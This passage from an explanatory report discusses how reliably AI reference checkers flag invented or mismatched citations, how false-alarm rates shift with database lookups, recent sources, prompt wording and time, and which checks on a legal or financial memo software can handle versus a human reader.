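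False alarms are also much less of a problem when errors are common. At least 14% of the references models produced in *GhostCite* were invalid. At that rate, nearly half of Sonnet's alarms would be correct. The same checker is more useful on a raw AI-written reference list than on a finished paper whose authors have already removed most of the errors.

Giving a checker access to databases can increase its false alarms. Kim and colleagues let some models make up to five lookups per reference, and Sonnet's false-alarm rate rose to about 3.4 times its rate without lookups. The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, but each database is missing many real papers. It works better to flag a reference only when several sources have no record of it, and to send unclear cases to a person. Likewise, an adviser who can't find a case in one free database should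 try another before deciding it is invented.

AI models that check references raise more false alarms on recent sources, because they haven't seen them in training. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of the good references in the main test and 76% in a set of newer papers. A checker like that would be least reliable on very recent sources, such as a court decision from last month that may have changed the law.

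False-alarm rates can also change with the prompt and over time. Rewording the prompt changed the same model's rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.7's rate rose from about 7% in May 2026 to 15% in September, on the same references and under the same model name. A firm that tests a checker once and relies on the result for a year could have twice as many false alarms as it planned for.

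### Which checks software can take over

Software checks text best when it compares it with an outside source. In the block-rearranging experiment that Samani and Atkeson describe, 40 of GPT-4's first 100 plans were valid. When a program tested each plan against the rules of the task and GPT-4 revised those that failed, 88 ended up valid. When GPT-4 judged its own plans instead, only 55 did. GPT-4's review added no independent source to compare the plans with, though newer models would probably judge better.

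The table sorts the checks on the adviser's memo by this standard.

| Question | Who can answer it, on present evidence |
|---|---|
| Does the cited source exist? | Software, with a person following up the alarms |
| Do the name, number and date belong together? | Mostly software, though subtle mismatches escape many checkers |
| Does a figure match the accounts? | Software, if it has the right accounts and looks at the right line |
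| Do the quoted words appear in the source? | Software that searches the full text; a person where the text isn't available |
| Does the source support the claim? | A reader |
| Does the memo leave anything out? | A reader who knows the client's situation |

The evidence for AI checkers is strongest on whether a cited source exists. Liu and colleagues' AI system reliably found invented court cases and mismatched names, and the best checkers of academic references caught nearly all the bad ones. Most AI checkers missed swapped authors and titles that differ from a real one by a word or two. Catching these errors requires exact comparison with a record, which an ordinary database program may do better than a language model.

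Lijo's reviewer caught every planted error in the figures when it looked up every line, and a simple program scored all the finished briefs against the filings. A firm that keeps its clients' accounts in a consistent electronic form could check the revenue figure the same way. Someone still has to check that the program has this year's accounts and that the memo is about the same company.

None of these results covers whether a source supports a claim. Kim and colleagues excluded the question from their test because it requires the full text. Liu and colleagues' system and the models in Demir's test struggled with it. An AI reviewer could still speed up the adviser's check by finding the passage she needs to read, but she would have to verify its judgment of whether the passage supports the claim.

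The adviser also needs to know which of these questions a checker has answered. If her software finds *Blackwell v. Eskin* in a database and marks the citation "verified", she may skip reading the decision and miss that it doesn't contain the rule the lawyer cited it for. "Case found" would be a safer label.
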